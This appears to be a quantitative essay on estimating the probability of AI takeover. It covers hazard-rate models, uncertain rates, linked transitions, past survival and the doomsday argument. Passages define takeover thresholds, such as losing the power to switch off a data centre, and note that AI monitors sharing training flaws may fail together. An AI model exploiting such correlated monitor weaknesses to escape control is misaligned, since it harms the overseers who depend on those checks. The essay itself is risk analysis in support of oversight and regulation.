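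Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and a footnote to the example discusses what they would count as an AI takeover. A takeover would probably happen in many steps, so people could date it from when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or from when more than a billion people are dead. The group prefers the early thresholds, because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the later ones. But a company could lose control of a data centre and get it back, so an assessor who counts that as a takeover will report a higher risk than one who counts only an irreversible loss of control, even if they agree about what is likely to happen.

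The regime also needs assessors willing to give a number. The research organisation METR already examines AI companies from the inside, but its risk report contains no quantitative estimate. The group expects companies to put pressure on anyone who produces one.

### Other estimates

Other people put the risk much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2025, in which the median answers were 5 to 10 percent. The researchers answered in 2023, so both sets of judgments are at least three years old, and the field changes quickly.

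A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386 and a 5 percent risk to 0.051, a ratio of 27. Some of this gap may not be disagreement, because the 75 percent applies to a world in which AI fully automates coding and companies then proceed at full speed. Someone who accepts that figure, but thinks there is only a one in three chance of such a takeoff by 2100, should put the risk from it by that date at 25 percent, and could agree with both the AI Futures Project and Samotsvety.

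The estimates would still have different uses. A government deciding whether to allow a full-speed takeoff needs the 75 percent estimate, because it is choosing whether the takeoff happens. If it used the 25 percent estimate, it would be counting its own possible refusal as a reason to think that going ahead is safe.

### Forecasts of capability

A model also needs estimates of how long the world will spend at each level. These come from forecasts of AI progress, which change often and differ between forecasters. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for AI that fully automates coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, according to the project, its members' median dates for this milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030, and each member was very uncertain.

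An earlier arrival slightly reduces state risk by shortening the time at the present level, but it can raise transition risk by much more. Suppose safety research lowers the transition risk by 10 percent a year and would have brought it down to 20 percent by late 2029. If the transition comes 18 months sooner, the risk is about 23 percent. At a background rate of 0.2 percent a year, the shorter wait reduces state risk by only 0.3 percentage points.

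The estimated risk by a fixed date can also rise because forecasters expect the transition sooner, even if they think it is no more dangerous. If the transition carries a 20 percent risk and has a 30 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028, the risk by then is 6 percent. If the chance that it happens by then rises to 60 percent, the risk doubles to 12 percent. A reader who sees only the totals might wrongly conclude that the forecasters had become more worried about alignment.

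### Why one total cannot identify the model

Suppose everyone agreed on a 25 percent risk by 2100. That total is a cumulative hazard of 0.288 over the next 74 years, so a model with one transition of risk p and a constant yearly rate r has to satisfy:

-ln(1 - p) + 74r = 0.288

This is one equation with two unknowns. It is satisfied by a single transition with a 25 percent risk and no yearly hazard, by a yearly hazard of 0.39 percent and no transition risk, or by a 10 percent transition risk and a yearly hazard of 0.25 percent.

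These models can imply opposite conclusions about delay. Suppose one more transition would take the world to a permanently safe level. If the whole 25 percent risk comes from that transition, waiting adds no risk, and ten years of research that cut the risk to 15 percent would raise the chance of survival from 75 to 85 percent. If the risk instead comes from staying at the present level, and the transition itself is safe, the same ten years would expose the world to a 3.8 percent risk for no benefit, so it should make the transition immediately.

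A third possibility is that a yearly hazard begins only when advanced AI arrives and never ends. In that case, a ten-year delay gives the world ten safe years and changes nothing afterwards.

Forecasts for several dates would narrow the choice. Each model in the table gives a 25 percent risk by 2100.

| Model | By 2040 | By 2070 | By 2100 | By 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 25 percent transition before 2040 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
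| 0.39 percent a year | 5.3% | 15.7% | 25% | 49.2% |
| 10 percent transition before 2040, plus 0.25 percent a year | 13.1% | 19.2% | 25% | 41.4% |
| One 25 percent transition, equally likely in any year up to 2100 | 4.7% | 14.9% | 25% | 25% |

A forecast for 2040 is enough to tell the first three models apart, but not to tell the second from the fourth. A single transition at an unknown date gives almost the same forecasts as a constant yearly rate until the period in which it could happen is over. The second and fourth models' forecasts for 2040 and 2070 differ by less than one percentage point, and no one's judgment is nearly that precise. Only their forecasts for 2200 differ clearly, and few people would claim to know much about risk that far ahead.

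Conditional forecasts are more useful. Suppose advanced AI has arrived and people are still safely in control five years later. Someone who believes in the fourth model should put the chance of catastrophe over the following 50 years at zero, while someone who believes in a constant risk of 0.39 percent a year should put it at about 18 percent. Forecasters could also estimate the transition risk separately for an arrival in 2030 and an arrival in 2040. The difference between the two estimates is the benefit they expect from waiting ten years. Binder's rule requires this number, which can't be worked out from an estimate of total risk.

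Asking forecasters for the parts as well as the total also lets us check whether their answers are consistent. If a forecaster's conditional answers imply a 40 percent risk by 2100 but their stated total is 25 percent, at least one of the answers is wrong. This doesn't make the judgments accurate, but it would show which model the forecaster has in mind.

### Averaging over uncertain rates

When the yearly rate is uncertain, putting its average into the formula understates the chance of long-term survival. Suppose someone gives even odds to rates of 0.1 percent and 2 percent a year. The chance of surviving a century is 90.5 percent at the lower rate and 13.5 percent at the higher one, so the overall chance is 52 percent. The average rate, 1.05 percent a year, would give only 35 percent.

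| Years | Chance of survival, averaging over both rates | Chance of survival at the average rate | Expected yearly rate for a world that has survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.0% | 0.96% |
| 50 | 66.0% | 59.2% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 35.0% | 0.35% |
| 500 | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.10% |

The two methods nearly agree for the first ten years, then diverge because worlds with the high rate are quickly eliminated and those that remain mostly have the low rate. The expected rate therefore falls from 1.05 percent at the start to 0.35 percent after a century, even though the rate in each world stays constant.

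If the uncertainty is spread over a continuous range of rates, the expected hazard rate falls more slowly but never stops falling. Suppose the yearly rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 percent, so every rate is possible but higher rates are less likely. The chance of surviving t years is then 1/(1 + t/100), which is 50 percent after a century and 9 percent after a thousand years. If the rate were known to be 1 percent, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 1 in 22,000. In the long run, the expected hazard rate falls like 1/t, which is just too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever.

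A falling hazard in real data can have the same cause. In METR's results, which Ord discusses, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded at about 6 percent of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20 percent. People may be good at correcting their earlier mistakes, which would lower the hazard for each person. Or each person may have a constant rate, with skilled people making up more of the successes on long tasks. Both explanations fit the overall success curve, just as several models fit the same total risk by 2100.

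This matters for the AI Futures Project's plan to take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. Suppose half the assessors put the combined hazard from all three companies at 0.2 percent a month and half put it at 5.8 percent. The average is 3 percent a month, which gives a 42 percent risk over 18 months. The correct figure is 35 percent, the average of the two groups' 18-month risks. The monthly figures give that total only if the regulator gives the optimists a little more weight after each month without a catastrophe, because each such month is evidence for their estimate.

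Uncertainty about a single transition works differently. If its risk is equally likely to be 5 or 35 percent, the chance of surviving it is 80 percent, the same as if the risk were known to be 20 percent. The world faces the transition only once, so there are no later rounds in which lower-risk worlds make up a growing share of the survivors. The right figure to use is therefore the mean of the possible risks, although surveys usually report the median. If nine people in ten put the risk at 5 percent and the tenth puts it at 80 percent, the median is 5 percent, but someone who trusts them all equally should use the mean, 12.5 percent.

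### Linked transitions

Uncertainty affects the total risk of a series of transitions if their risks depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose a world faces two transitions, each with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe when taken alone. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that current methods of aligning AI do not work at all, which would make both transitions fatal, and that both are safe otherwise. The total risk is then only 10 percent, because surviving the first transition would show that the methods work and that the second is safe.

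Most plausible cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is hard, in which case each transition carries a 50 percent risk, and that otherwise there is no risk. Each transition alone then has a 10 percent risk, but the total for both is 15 percent. If the world survives the first transition, the estimated risk of the second should fall from 10 to 5.6 percent.

The gap widens as the number of transitions grows. Ten independent transitions of 10 percent each carry a total risk of 65 percent. In the case with a 20 percent chance that alignment is hard, the total risk for ten transitions is just under 20 percent, and further transitions cannot push it above 20 percent.

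The combined formula is correct in all these cases if each input is conditional on survival so far. In the last example, the first two inputs should be 10 and 5.6 percent. If an expert estimates that a typical new generation of AI would carry a 10 percent risk, entering that figure for every generation overstates the total risk if the generations' risks are positively correlated.

Nuclear engineers who ignored such links would make the opposite mistake and underestimate the risk, because their backup systems fail only when every generator fails. If two generators each had a 0.22 percent chance of not starting, and the failures were independent, both would fail about once in 200,000 emergencies. For reactors that need one of two generators, Ma puts the average chance that the whole emergency power system fails to start at about 1 in 1,100. The difference comes partly from maintenance and faults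 in other equipment, and partly from single causes that disable both generators. Analysts estimate these common-cause failures separately.

Links between failures therefore make a system safer if it needs every part to work, as when humanity must survive a series of transitions that could each be fatal. They make a system more dangerous if it needs only one part to work, which is the case for humanity's safeguards. If a company uses three AI systems to monitor a fourth, and all of them learned the same bad habits from the same training data, the three monitors may provide little more protection than one.

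The 1 percent monthly limit per company also depends on such links. If three companies have equal and independent risks, a total of 40 percent allows each a risk of 15.7 percent over the whole takeoff. If one shared flaw decided the outcome for all three, those same individual risks would give a total of only 15.7 percent. A regulator willing to accept 40 percent could then allow each company 2.8 percent a month over 18 months, about three times the limit for independent companies. Companies that use similar architectures and copy one another's methods are probably somewhere between these extremes.

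### What does past survival show?

The falling expected rate in the table suggests that humanity can learn about the risk it faces from its past survival. Suppose that someone in 1949, at the start of the nuclear standoff, thought the yearly rate was equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 percent. The chance of surviving the next 77 years was 93 percent at the lower rate and 21 percent at the higher one. Survival to 2026 should therefore raise the probability of the lower rate from 50 to 81 percent and reduce the expected rate from 1.05 to 0.46 percent.

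Going 77 years without a catastrophe is useful evidence against very high yearly rates but weak evidence for very low ones. As a rule of thumb, T years without a catastrophe rule out yearly rates above 3/T with 95 percent confidence. For 77 years, the limit is about 3.9 percent. At a yearly rate of 1 percent, ten times the Stern Review's 0.1 percent, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of lasting this long, so our survival would hardly be surprising.

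Survivorship bias may affect the ceilings on natural risk. It also leads to a stronger objection, that survival is not evidence about the rate. Anyone who looks back in 2026 will find that the world has lasted until 2026, whatever the rate was. On this view, the 81 percent should go back to 50 percent and the expected rate to 1.05 percent.

A surgical example shows why many people resist this conclusion. Suppose a patient thinks it equally likely that her surgeon loses 1 percent or 50 percent of patients. If she wakes up, she should surely think better of him, and the usual calculation gives a 66 percent probability that his rate is 1 percent. The fact that only patients who wake up can do this calculation does not make it wrong, since she could have worked out beforehand what she ought to believe if she woke.

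The objector can reply that the patient existed beforehand and might not have woken, whereas most people alive today were born after 1949 and would never have existed if the world had ended that year. There may also be many civilisations in the universe. Some would survive 77 dangerous years even at a high yearly hazard rate, so it is unsurprising that someone can look back on such a long period of survival. The two sides then disagree about whether people should reason as if they could have been any observer who might have existed, or only one of those who actually do.

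The same choice decides whether the doomsday argument works, which concludes from our place in history that humanity will probably die out soon. Suppose humanity will either die out soon or grow until a million times as many people have lived. If you are equally likely to be any human who ever lives, then in the second case your chance of being born this early is only one in a million. Even odds between the two futures then become about a million to one in favour of dying out soon.

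*Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) examines how the argument changes if there are many civilisations. A person born early could then belong to any of them, so being early tells us nothing specific about ours. But it does suggest that large civilisations are rare, because otherwise most people would live in one. If we start by treating every possible fraction of long-lived civilisations as equally likely, this evidence lowers our chance of becoming one of them from 50 percent to about 7 percent. With two independent threats, the chance falls from 25 percent to about 1 percent.

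These results depend heavily on the starting beliefs. Gerig and colleagues compare two ways of being unsure how many threats a civilisation faces, assuming that half of all civilisations survive each threat and that the long-lived ones are a billion times larger than the others. In one version, large numbers of threats quickly become very improbable, and our final chance of long-term survival is about 2 percent. In the other, they become improbable more slowly, and the final chance is about 4 in a million. Before anyone takes our early birth into account, the two versions give nearly the same chance of survival, about 40 percent. (The paper puts it at about 80 percent, but its own formulas give half that.)

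The doomsday argument fails if people should reason as if they could have been anyone who might have existed. The authors disagree about whether people should. Reasoning this way would also restore the ordinary inference from survival to a low hazard rate, since a low rate leaves more people alive to look back. So someone who rejects the doomsday argument on these grounds should accept that 77 years of survival are some evidence of a low rate.

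However this dispute ends, past survival is direct evidence only about levels the world has already reached. People have used AI chatbots on a large scale for about four years, which by the same rule of thumb excludes only a hazard above 0.75 a year, equivalent to a 53 percent chance of losing control each year. Those years are evidence about much stronger systems only to the extent that today's systems and the stronger ones are safe for the same reasons. If a method that keeps today's models under control would also work on their successors, each uneventful year is mildly encouraging. If the successors could fail in a way that today's models are too weak to, the record would be just as uneventful until the transition.
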